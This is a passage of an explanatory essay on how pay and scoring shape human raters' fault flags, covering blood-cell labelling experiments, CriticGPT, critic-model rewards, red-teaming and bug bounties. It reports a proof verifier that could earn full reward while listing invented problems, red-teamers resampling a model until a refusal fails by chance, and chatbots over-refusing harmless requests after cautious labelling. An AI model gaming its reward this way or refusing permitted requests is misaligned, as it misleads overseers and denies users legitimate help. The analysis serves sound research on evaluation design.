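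*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much a vote is worth when voters share mistakes. If γ is the correlation between two raters' votes, n raters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. Among the sound items in this example γ is 0.49, so five raters are worth about 1.7, and even a thousand would be worth only about two.

Real crowds can come close to this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (*Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, 2026) asked 97 people on DiagnosUs, the Centaur Labs app, whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which can be a sign of leukaemia. Half the cells were blasts. Majority votes among five raters wrongly flagged 32% of the healthy cells. Majority votes among all the raters who had seen a picture, about 62 on average, still flagged 22% of the healthy cells, though they missed under 2% of the blasts. If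 the raters had made their mistakes independently, the larger crowd would have flagged about 4% of the healthy cells.

These raters competed for prizes based on accuracy, so a recall bonus can't explain their leniency. The researchers suspect it came from the raters' medical training, since in medicine a miss often counts as worse than a false alarm. The experiment also had a second group of 78 people, who gave probabilities instead of yes/no answers. Across both groups, 75 people gave an occupation, and most of those worked or studied in medicine.

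In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) propose software that allows for the possibility that reviewers agree because they share a bias, rather than because the label is right. They prove that a customer who treats reviewers with a shared bias as independent can become almost certain of a wrong label. After each review, the software decides whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a fresh label, send the item to an arbiter or give up. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the expected cost of mistakes and checks by about 5% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately.

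That gain is modest, and a new rater on the same recall bonus would probably repeat the mistake. A customer who pays the first raters for recall should pay the checkers differently, for example by the hour or for accuracy.

### An experiment with the mix of gold items

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment by the same research group on the DiagnosUs app, with 290 people who judged blood cells in prize contests. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups, but users still chose whether to enter a contest. Two of the six researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs.

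Two thirds of the pictures in each contest were ordinary items without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The rest were gold items, and raters saw the right answer after judging each one. In two groups 20% of the gold items showed blasts, and in the other two 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give the probability of a blast. People had to judge at least 200 pictures to qualify for one of 12 prizes, worth from $1 to $30. The yes/no groups were ranked by accuracy on the gold items, and the probability groups by a quadratic score, which is a proper scoring rule.

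When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individual raters missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the ordinary items and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When half the gold items were blasts, raters missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more healthy cells, so the two error rates were much closer. This happened with both kinds of answer.

Neither scoring method gave extra credit for finding a blast, and the ordinary pictures were the same in all four groups, so raters became readier to flag because they saw more blasts among the gold items. They may have come to expect blasts more often, or they may have been following the score, which counted only gold items. When half the gold items showed blasts, a yes/no rater's best strategy was to flag any ordinary cell with more than a 20% chance of being a blast, compared with 50% when the gold items matched the ordinary ones. The experiment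 can't separate these explanations. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* at least suggests that feedback matters. Novices and experts adjusted their criterion to the share of blasts only when they got feedback, and in the main experiment feedback didn't make them better at telling the cells apart.

A customer who gets too many false flags can therefore try using fewer faulty gold items before she changes anyone's pay. To compare two pay schemes, she needs to keep the mix of gold items the same in both, or she may mistake an effect of the feedback for an effect of pay.

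Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which 57 students, told how common blasts were, judged the same kind of cell. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When 90% were blasts, individuals wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy cells. Adding voters increased this error too, because when most people get an item wrong, a larger group is more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

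### Recalibrating probabilities

When raters give probabilities, the customer can correct them using the gold items. Both blood-cell papers replace each stated probability p with a new value f, where

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The computer chooses α and β to fit the answers to the gold items. An α between 0 and 1 pulls an overconfident rater's answers towards 50%, and a negative β lowers the answers of a rater who is too ready to see faults. For instance, an α of 0.5 and a β of −1 turn 80% into 42% and 50% into 27%.

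The earlier correction for raters who earn triple points on faulty items is a special case, with α = 1 and β ≈ −1.1.

In the 290-person experiment, the researchers fitted the formula to each rater, then averaged nine raters' probabilities and fitted it again to the averages. The table shows the results for the groups whose gold items were 20% blasts, with any probability above 50% counted as a flag.

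| Labels | Blasts missed | Healthy cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One rater, recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine raters, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine recalibrated raters | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine recalibrated raters, average recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

The first correction made misses much more common. When blasts are rare and the rater isn't very good, a well-calibrated answer seldom goes above 50%. Averaging nine cautious answers gives another cautious answer, even though nine people leaning the same way are stronger evidence than one. About three quarters of the pictures with an average between 29% and 43% showed blasts, and the second correction moved many of these averages above 50%. Averaging nine uncorrected probabilities also led to fewer misses than counting nine yes/no votes, so the slider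 helped even without recalibration.

The companion study, where half of all cells were blasts, is a better test of whether recalibration can remove false flags. The researchers corrected each rater only once. Using all the probabilities for each picture, the crowd wrongly flagged 23% of healthy cells before the correction and 6% after it, and missed under 1% of the blasts either way. Individual raters were no more accurate after the correction. The crowd improved because the correction moved the answers of poor but confident raters close to 50%, where they had less influence on the average.

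Recalibration doesn't always reduce false flags. In another experiment in the same paper, a crowd of 360 less skilled raters from Amazon's marketplace wrongly flagged 17% of healthy cells before recalibration and 24% after. Overall accuracy still rose from 82% to 85%, because misses fell from 20% to about 6%. Six gold answers per person were enough for most of the gain.

Once the probabilities are well calibrated, a customer can choose a cut-off other than 50%. But if faults are more common among her gold items than among the ordinary ones, the corrected probabilities will be too high for the ordinary items. If 50% of the gold items and 20% of the ordinary ones have faults, she should subtract another 1.4 (the logarithm of 4) from β.

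### A second reader

A second reader can also check the first reader's marks directly. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation* with 18 professional translators, who highlighted errors in translated news across two language pairs. In a second round, the translators received texts that were already marked and could delete, change or add marks. Nobody told them whether the existing marks were their own, a colleague's or a computer program's.

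| For every 100 existing marks, the second reader | Her own marks | A colleague's marks | A program's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10–11 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Changed | 6–8 | 12–13 | 23–28 |
| Kept | 81–83 | 62–67 | 48 |
| Added | 30–41 | 55–59 | 174–202 |

Second readers checking a colleague's work added far more marks than they deleted, leaving about 134 for every 100 they started with. Many of the new marks were probably right, because separate groups of translators agreed more closely on where the errors were after a second reading.

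The case for paying for recall first is weaker if the second reader reads the whole text instead of only the flagged words. She can then add faults the first reader missed, so the first reader has less reason to mark doubtful words just in case.

The researchers also planted false marks to see whether second readers trusted existing marks too much. Each false mark labelled a major error of a random type on a word or two that none of three earlier translators had marked. In one language pair, second readers deleted 82% of the false marks and kept 13% unchanged. In the other, they deleted 71% and kept 25% unchanged. One translator kept 79% of the false marks.

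If a checker deleted false flags at those rates and never deleted a correct one, the lenient rater's 360 flags would be reduced to all 90 correct ones and between 48 and 79 false ones, a precision of 0.53 to 0.65. Actual precision could well be lower, because a false flag that a rater placed on a doubtful item is harder to dismiss than one placed at random.

A much larger project also had reviewers who simply approved what they saw. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 74,000 labels of storm and other disaster damage to buildings, mostly made by high-school students. A single reviewer checked each label, and then a committee did. The committee still changed 7% of labels on drone images, 14% on images from crewed aircraft and 21% on satellite images. Most of its changes were to labels the reviewer had left alone. When a reviewer had changed a label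 on an aircraft or satellite image, the committee restored the original label only about one time in ten. Nobody checked the committee's answers on the ground, so its changes measure disagreement and not necessarily error.

### Paying for repeated labels

Having five people judge 1,000 items takes 5,000 judgments. A customer can cut this to 2,440 by having one lenient rater judge every item first and sending only her 360 flags to the other four. If the raters are independent, keeping the flags that at least three of the four confirm leaves 85 faults and 23 sound items, compared with 92 and 28 for full voting under the four-in-five rule. The first rater's recall does matter here, because the others never see the faults she missed.

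Adding raters to a majority vote is a slow way to remove false flags. If raters work independently and each flags 30% of sound items, a majority vote needs nine of them to bring its false-alarm rate below 10%, which still leaves about 89 false flags in the 1,000 items. Requiring four votes out of five leaves 28, with little more than half as many raters.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, looked for answers a customer could skip collecting. On a professional platform, 94 people gave over a million answers to yes/no questions about pictures of people in traffic, such as whether somebody was on a bicycle. Between 5 and 12 people answered each question. The researchers predicted which answers would disagree with the final majority and simulated cancelling them in advance. They could drop 35% of the answers and leave more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged.

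The method saves money when the majority is right. A customer with over-inclusive raters should be wary of it, because it removes the raters who are likely to disagree with the majority. If most raters flag too much, the ones removed include the few who don't.

Another option is to choose raters by their past accuracy. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a simple vote among app users labelled 78.2% of skin pictures correctly, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Selecting the best raters and giving more weight to the most accurate added three to four percentage points. The gain was only one to two points on measures that count each kind of picture equally.

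### What false flags do to a trained model

False flags that remain in the labels affect a model differently depending on how they are spread. Suppose raters flag 90% of faulty items and 30% of sound ones, whatever the items look like. If an item has a probability p of being faulty, a model trained to predict the flags will learn to give it a score of about

0.30 + 0.60 × p

If the customer has the model flag every item it scores above 0.5, it will flag those with more than a 33% chance of being faulty. She can restore the threshold to a 50% chance by raising the cut-off to 0.6. The model still ranks items in the right order, but it needs more examples to learn that order from noisy labels.

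This remedy doesn't work when false flags are concentrated on one kind of item. If raters flag nearly every joke about religion, the model learns to score such jokes as faulty, and any cut-off high enough to avoid flagging them will also miss real faults with similar scores. A chatbot trained on such flags may refuse harmless requests of the same kind.

Models can learn this sort of mistake almost perfectly. In one test in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), researchers changed 40% of the labels in some picture classes to a similar class, such as from deer to horse. The trained models repeated at least 99% of the wrong labels. The models had trained on these pictures, so the result doesn't show how often they would make the same mistake on new ones.

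The researchers could also find many of the errors by auditing the finished model. When they compared a mislabelled picture with a correctly labelled one, their method rated the mislabelled picture as more suspicious 99% of the time in a collection with ten classes and about 94% of the time in one with a hundred. But they had chosen the wrong labels at random within each class, and rater mistakes that follow a consistent pattern would probably be harder to detect.

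Epping and colleagues tested their models on new pictures. In the companion study, yes/no labels from five raters were 79% accurate, and models trained on them were 83% accurate, so the models partly averaged out the scattered mistakes. Labels based on all the raters' votes were 88% accurate, and models trained on those were 90% accurate. Training on recalibrated labels from all raters raised the models' accuracy to 96%. In the 290-person experiment, models trained on yes/no labels from the groups whose gold items included few blasts missed 24% of blasts, while the labels missed 28%. Models reproduced most of the raters' bias, and their predicted probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on.

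The customer should therefore measure a model's misses and false alarms separately. Two models with the same F1 can make very different mistakes, so *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of programs that detect hateful posts, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the miss rate. A negative result means that the model flags too much.

Strict filtering can also harm a model trained on the labels. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) reports that a text classifier lost accuracy faster when researchers removed correct examples of a category than when they added wrong ones. This is partly because removing examples leaves less to learn from. In a test closer to flagging, the researchers relabelled examples as "unknown", and once they had relabelled more than a certain share, the classifier called everything unknown. A missed fault likewise stays in the training data, marked as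 sound. A customer who keeps only unanimous flags could therefore train a model to overlook the faults her raters disagreed about.

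## Flags and critiques collected as human feedback

Chatbot developers also pay people to look for faults. Raters mark unsafe answers, point out wrong steps in a line of reasoning, write critiques of answers, and search for prompts that make a model fail. In each task the rater decides how much to report, so a score that favours recall could lead them to report faults they are less sure of, as it could for someone highlighting names in emails. The tasks differ in what counts as a false alarm and in how easy one is to catch.

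| Task | What a false alarm is | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking unsafe answers | A harmless answer marked as unsafe | A second rater can apply the same written policy, but borderline answers remain a matter of opinion |
| Marking wrong steps in reasoning | A valid step marked as wrong | Usually in mathematics, if the checker knows the subject |
| Writing critiques | A problem that doesn't exist or is too trivial to mention | Running the code can show whether a bug is real, but not whether it matters |
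| Finding prompts that make a model fail | A harmless answer reported as a failure, or a failure that others have already reported | Anyone can rerun the prompt, though the model may answer differently |

The wording of the task can limit how much a rater over-reports. For example, a rater who has to mark only the first wrong step in a solution can't add extra marks, though she can still stop too early, at a step that is unusual but not wrong.

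### OpenAI's study of code critiques

In 2024, OpenAI trained a language model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code from ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because its raters judged both missed bugs and invented ones. The raters came from the contractors who helped to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python.

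Each rater compared four critiques of the same code, without knowing who or what had written them, and answered these questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out a particular bug that the researchers already knew about?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

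The first two questions measure something like recall. The next two ask only whether there was at least one false alarm, so a critique with one invented bug and a critique with six could get the same answer. Raters could penalize the five extra invented bugs only through the overall rating.

OpenAI used the overall rating for training. It trained a reward model to predict that rating, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The instructions told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, so each rater had to decide how many nitpicks would outweigh finding a real bug.

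Raters agreed much more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or missed something else. A developer who wanted to pay for good critiques would therefore find it easiest to reward catching known bugs, but that bonus would favour recall alone.

Longer critiques were more likely to catch a bug and also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. To control the balance, the researchers had the program generate 28 candidate critiques and choose the one with the highest value of

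predicted rating + w × number of comments

where w is a fixed bonus for each comment. An extra comment helps a critique win if it lowers the predicted rating by less than w. The program thus pays itself by the mark, and a higher w makes it accept more doubtful comments. The researchers tried four values of w, for which CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five comments. As the number rose, critiques became more comprehensive and contained more spurious claims.

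McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance was best for training a chatbot, because testing each setting would have meant collecting a separate set of human feedback and training a separate model, which they considered too expensive. Their standard version averaged four comments.

Without the bonus for comments, CriticGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT, with much higher precision and, in one test, lower recall. The researchers attribute the lower recall partly to a shorter training run. Even so, training on the raters' overall judgments doesn't seem to have made the model flag as much as possible.

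### How the raters themselves behaved

The same raters also wrote critiques, taking a median of about 50 minutes for each. Their critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the models' did, but caught fewer of the inserted bugs. The researchers think this was mainly because people made fewer comments. On code with natural errors, raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

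Some raters were given a CriticGPT draft to edit, and they often deleted comments and less often added any. Their edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. The translators who re-checked colleagues' marks, by contrast, added many more marks than they deleted. A second reader who starts from a long list of doubtful comments may see the job mainly as removing the bad ones.

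Another test suggests that raters may often flag too little. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it claimed to have found a problem, they asked people to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated only 6% similarly badly. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers for the first group and may also have persuaded some people.

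Much of the training data came from code into which contractors had inserted bugs. After inserting a bug, a contractor described it as if she had caught it in a review, then rated her description alongside three critiques from models. Contractors typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful. For the final evaluation, the researchers made sure nobody rated her own work.

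An inflated rating of this kind could be gaming or an honest mistake. A contractor who inserted the bug knows what her description means and may not notice what it leaves out. McAleese and colleagues give no figure for the inflation and don't report that anyone's pay depended on these ratings.

They also didn't vary the contractors' pay, so we can't tell from their study whether a bonus for each bug would have led people to write longer critiques or invent bugs. A more experienced reviewer checked a median of 14% of each contractor's comparison tasks, which may have discouraged careless ratings. None of the feedback projects described below randomly assigned raters to a recall-weighted bonus either, so the experiments with light curves, typos and faces are still the closest evidence on pay.

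### Critic models trained to find errors

Researchers have since trained other critic models, often with rewards that a computer calculates. These models show which loopholes a reward leaves open, but they are a poor guide to how people respond to a bonus, because they are trained on one reward over thousands of examples, have no wages to lose and don't get tired.

Critics often flag too few steps at first. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that criticises each step of its own reasoning. After learning from examples, the model accepted 94% of the correct steps but caught only 31% of the wrong ones. It flagged 11% of all steps, although about 20% were wrong. Rewarding accurate critiques substantially raised the share of errors it caught.

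Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the individual steps, and in a check on whole answers it matched known results only about 90% of the time. If it also misjudged 10% of the correct steps and 10% of the wrong ones, the true share of wrong steps would be about 12.5%, and most of the apparent under-flagging would disappear.

A reward can treat misses and false alarms equally and still lead to too few flags. In *DeepCritic* (2025), a critic gets one point for a correct verdict on a mathematical solution and nothing otherwise. The verdict is either the number of the first wrong step or "no error". Suppose the critic assigns a 40% chance that a solution is correct, a 30% chance that the first error is at step 3, and a 30% chance that it is at step 5. The critic maximises its expected reward by reporting no error, because that is the verdict most likely to be correct, even though it puts the chance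 of an error at 60%.

*DeepCritic* tests critics using the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on incorrect solutions and one on correct ones. A critic that flags every solution gets every correct one wrong, so it scores zero. Ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would give it a fairly high score if many of the solutions were wrong. Customers could score raters in the same way as *DeepCritic*, provided they have enough clean gold items.

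*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a reward closer to a recall bonus. Researchers trained several versions of a model to judge whether statements were correct, and one version earned an additional reward for correctly predicting the label "incorrect". Only this version consistently beat the starting model, both in F1 on incorrect sentences and in the share of incorrect answers it detected. A version with a reward for correctness alone did worse than the starting model on both measures. This fits the earlier point that extra weight on recall can help a judge who flags too little. But neither measure gives the false-alarm rate, so the model may also have flagged more correct sentences.

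### Full marks for invented faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a loophole that is closer to gaming. They trained a model to check mathematical proofs. For each proof, this verifier lists the problems it has found and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was

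1 − |its score − the experts' score|

This formula doesn't encourage the verifier to score proofs too harshly, because a score that is too low reduces the reward as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose the verifier assigns a proof a 40% chance of being complete, a 35% chance of having minor errors and a 25% chance of having a fatal one. Its expected reward is 0.575 if it gives a 1, 0.675 if it gives a 0.5 and 0.425 if it gives a 0, so it should give a 0.5.

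But the reward didn't depend on the list of problems. On a flawed proof, the verifier could get full marks by giving the right score and listing problems that weren't there. A rater who earns a bonus for correctly marking an answer as unsafe can likewise make up her reasons if nobody reads them.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts judge some of the verifier's analyses, then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis full of invented problems earned little even if its score was right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

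The meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. Shao and colleagues also don't report how many problems the verifier listed before and after, so their results don't show whether the original reward had increased the number of flags.

*CAPE* (2025) uses the same kind of check and reports that the rate of invented problems fell from 19% to 4%. Its program keeps a problem only if a second model rates it highly enough. To judge the check, a customer would also need to know how many real problems it deleted, because a filter that deleted nearly everything would also remove most invented ones.

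Shao and colleagues later used the same division of labour to label new proofs automatically. The model generates many analyses of each proof, and further runs of the model check the analyses that report a problem. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score pass, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem passes any check, the proof counts as complete. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. The researchers found that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, so it makes sense here to collect many flags first and filter them later. They report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments and that this process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

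*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI models for research in economic theory, describes a checker that objected to unfamiliar conventions and demanded needless generality. A person had to separate the valid objections from the false ones, and the author didn't measure how well that went. The author was more worried about mistakes that both the writer and the checker would miss, which can happen when they share blind spots.

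### When a critique makes the answer worse

A false alarm may do no harm if its reader ignores it, so some researchers look at how the work changes after a critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how many wrong solutions become right after a critique and how many right ones become wrong. Measuring both for human critics would show whether their extra comments help or merely cause needless changes.

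*ReCrit* (2026) builds this into a reward for a model that revises its own answers. The model gets the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and the largest penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It gets a small reward for keeping a right answer and a small penalty for staying wrong. The paper argues that a reward based only on whether the final answer is correct would encourage unnecessary changes.

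This argument depends on the exact amounts. Let p be the probability that the first answer is wrong, and q the probability that a revision would fix it. If only the final answer counts, revising raises the expected score when pq is greater than 1 − p. The same condition applies under *ReCrit* if its two large amounts are equal and its two small amounts are equal. *ReCrit* sets a stricter condition for revising only if the penalty for spoiling a right answer plus the reward for keeping one is greater than the reward for a correction plus the penalty for staying wrong. A learner that doesn't maximise its expected score perfectly might still respond to the two rewards differently.

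None of this work cleanly measures how much more a critic flags when false alarms aren't penalized. CriticGPT's bonus for comments comes closest, since raising it led to critiques that listed more real bugs and more spurious ones. But the program used the bonus only to choose among finished critiques, not to train the model.

### Paying people to make a model fail

In red-teaming, people try to make a model give a harmful or wrong answer so that its developer can fix the weakness. If the project pays for each accepted report and doesn't penalize rejected ones, a tester's only reason not to report an answer is the effort of writing it up, as with pay per mark. If the bonus is $10 and she values that effort at 50 cents, she gains on average by reporting any answer with more than a 5% chance of acceptance, including many that she doesn't consider harmful.

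A rater could also repeat a prompt until the model fails by chance, then report that failure. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The project could rerun each prompt ten times and pay only if the model fails at least three times, which would exclude nearly all such reports. But this would also hide rare failures, which matter if millions of people use the model, so the project should set the rule according to what it wants to learn.

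The contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT did a similar job. OpenAI asked them to test each bug on a critic model and confirm that the model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they say it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The rule was lenient even as written. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of escaping at least once in three attempts. That chance would rise to 61% if a contractor could run the whole test up to three times. A contractor in a hurry could therefore keep retrying an easy bug instead of thinking of a harder one.

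A bug can pass such a test and still be unlike anything a chatbot would write. Inserted bugs were, on average, more severe and harder to find than the natural errors that raters had caught. CriticGPT learnt not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. People who try to beat a model can therefore supply real failures and still give a misleading picture of which failures are common.

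### Bug bounties

Software companies and projects have paid outsiders to report security flaws for years, and their experience gives some idea of what happens when anyone can report a fault and there is little penalty for being wrong. In a typical bug bounty program, the software's owner pays only for reports it has confirmed.

Suppose the bounty is $500 and a report takes $25 worth of work. Reporting pays if the chance of success is above 5%. If an AI tool cuts the cost of a report to $1, the threshold drops to 0.2%, so people can end up sending many more reports even if the bounty stays the same. A $25 deposit that people lose if their report is wrong would bring the threshold back to about 5%.

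The best-documented case is curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, gave the figures in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. In earlier years, more than 15% of the vulnerability reports curl received were real. In 2025, it received twice as many reports as in 2024, but fewer than 5% were real. If 2024 was a typical year, the project checked twice as many reports and found about a third fewer vulnerabilities. In early 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none was a vulnerability.

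The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026. In its notice, as reported in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project complained of "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg told Computer Weekly that leaving HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports, had an immense impact on the number of reports.

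Any drop in reports had ended by April, when they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. He received seven reports that week and confirmed one. In October, eight months after the payments ended, he announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that people would have to report minor flaws publicly, because the maintainers could no longer cope with the volume.

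But the reports had improved. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring, although every report in recent months had involved AI to some extent. The share of reports he confirmed rose from under 5% in 2025 to more than 11% in 2026.

Stenberg mainly credits better tools for this change, though a critic of bounties would also have predicted it. He pointed out in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that many other projects had seen the same change, including some that don't use HackerOne. The bounty ended just as AI models were getting much better at finding flaws, so nobody can separate the two effects. The rising number of reports does show that people will send in plenty without a bounty.

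Over-inclusion can also occur without a bounty or a human reporter. In November, an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong because the proposed fix would have created the reported flaw. The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for anything worth fixing. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they called a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure.

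### Other bounties and their limits on reports

On other bounty platforms, valid reports have increased while their share of the total has fallen. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague said submissions had grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times, which means the valid share fell by about a third. Most of the other reports were duplicates, out of scope, spam or merely informative, and a growing number were still waiting for a decision. She couldn't say how much of the increase came from AI.

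Standoff Bug Bounty, a Russian platform, received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025, according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума*. It accepted 4,700 of them, or about a quarter. In the same months of 2025 it accepted 3,200, which was at least 39% of the reports it received. Confirmed flaws of high or critical severity rose by 68% over the same period, so an owner who cares mainly about serious flaws may think the extra checking worthwhile.

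Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google said the vast majority of the automated reports it received were invalid. Kommersant reported that Intel ended its cash rewards in September.

Others limit how many reports each person can send. HackerOne's customers set limits according to people's track records, so a wrong report can reduce someone's future chances to report even though there is no fine. Apple makes researchers who reach its cap wait 30 days, although they can ask for a higher cap. In The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, a small Italian company says the cap kept it from reporting a flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac. Apple has since contacted the company. A cap reduces the number of reports to check,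 but it also blocks some good ones unless it depends on how often a person has been right.

Raters who flag chatbot answers usually judge items that a customer has given them, for cents or an hourly wage, whereas bounty hunters choose where to look and may earn thousands. The customer can also mix gold items into a rater's work. But a security flaw is easier to verify than an unsafe answer, because the reporter can often demonstrate an attack. If owners still struggle to sort security reports, a developer who pays for every reported chatbot failure should expect to spend a good deal on checking.

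### Cautious labels and refused requests

If raters flag too many requests as harmful, a chatbot that learns from their labels may refuse harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate makes many of the flags wrong. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful and raters flag 95% of those. If they also flag 1% of the harmless requests, 34% of all flags are wrong, and if they flag 5%, 72% are wrong. A developer can choose riskier requests for labelling, so that more of them are harmful, but the harmless ones among them will be harder to recognise.

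Models trained to recognise blood cells learned their raters' bias, but that doesn't establish that cautious raters cause chatbots to refuse too much. Refusals can have other causes. A developer may decide that one harmful answer is worse than a hundred needless refusals and set a low cut-off for refusing. Its policy may also forbid a whole topic, in which case raters who flag harmless questions about that topic are only following instructions.

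To test whether overly free flagging causes refusals, the developer could train the same model twice on the same requests, once with labels from raters who flag freely and once with labels from raters who flag sparingly. It could then compare how often the two versions refuse requests that experts consider harmless. None of the feedback studies described here made this comparison. A simpler check is to take harmless requests that a chatbot refuses and look up how raters labelled the most similar requests in its training data. If they labelled those as harmless, the developer should look for another cause.

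## Bonuses for choosing the better of two model answers

A rater who only picks the better of two chatbot answers can't flag too much, because choosing one answer means rejecting the other. Suppose she believes the probability that the first answer is better is q. If the bonus for a right choice is the same for either answer, she should pick the first when q is above 0.5. A bigger bonus or a fine for wrong choices gives her more reason to read carefully, but the threshold stays at 0.5.

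Raters would lean toward one side if it paid more, as in the dot experiment, but a developer that shuffles the order of the answers has no reason to pay unequally. The problem returns when the form also lets raters call a tie, reject both answers or report harm.

### Ties, rejections and harm flags

A tie button that earns a fixed number of points works like the "I'm not sure" option described earlier. Suppose a tie earns 0.8 points, a right choice one point and a wrong choice nothing. A rater who is 75% sure which answer is better then scores more on average by calling a tie, and the developer loses a useful opinion.

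The developer could instead pay for a tie only when the known answer is a tie. But if all its gold pairs have an obvious winner, a tie never earns the bonus, and a rater who notices this does best by always picking a side.

Raters are most tempted to press a "both bad" button when the two answers are close in quality. Let r be the chance that both answers are bad, and s the chance that the rater would pick the better one if they aren't both bad. If every right response earns one point, "both bad" has the higher expected score when r is above s/(1 + s). That threshold is 0.47 for a rater who is 90% sure which answer is better, but only 0.33 for one who can't tell. If correctly rejecting a bad pair earns three points, the thresholds fall to 0.23 and 0.14.

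With a harm flag, the rater judges answers one at a time again, so the points formula applies. If catching an unsafe answer earns three points, correctly passing a safe one earns one, and errors score zero, she maximizes her expected score by flagging any answer she thinks is more than 25% likely to be unsafe. On 100 answers that she thinks are each 30% likely to be unsafe, she expects 90 points for flagging them all and 70 for passing them all, even though she expects 70 of the flags to be wrong. Deducting two points for each false alarm would raise the threshold back to 50%.

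Extra credit for safety can also distort the choice between two answers when the form has no harm flag. Suppose a rater earns three points for picking a safe answer over an unsafe one, and one point for picking the better of two safe answers. If the first answer is more helpful but might be unsafe, and the second is a polite refusal, the rater scores more on average by choosing the refusal once the first answer has more than a 25% chance of being unsafe. The developer could then train its model on refusals that the raters think are probably unnecessary.

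Researchers can also turn harm flags into comparisons later. To test programs that predict people's preferences, Liu, Cai and colleagues took a public set of safety labels, kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and counted the safe answer as preferred. If a developer trained a model on pairs made this way, a false flag on a good answer could teach the model to prefer a worse one.

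### A bonus test with gold pairs

Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a contract that offers base pay plus a bonus for passing a test. They treat it as a game in two moves. The developer first announces the base pay, the bonus and the test. The rater then decides how committed to be, weighing the money she expects against the effort. She dislikes risk, and each further improvement in her work takes more effort than the last. The developer sees only her answers to n gold pairs, not her commitment.

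In one version of the model, her chance of choosing the better answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−θ × gap))

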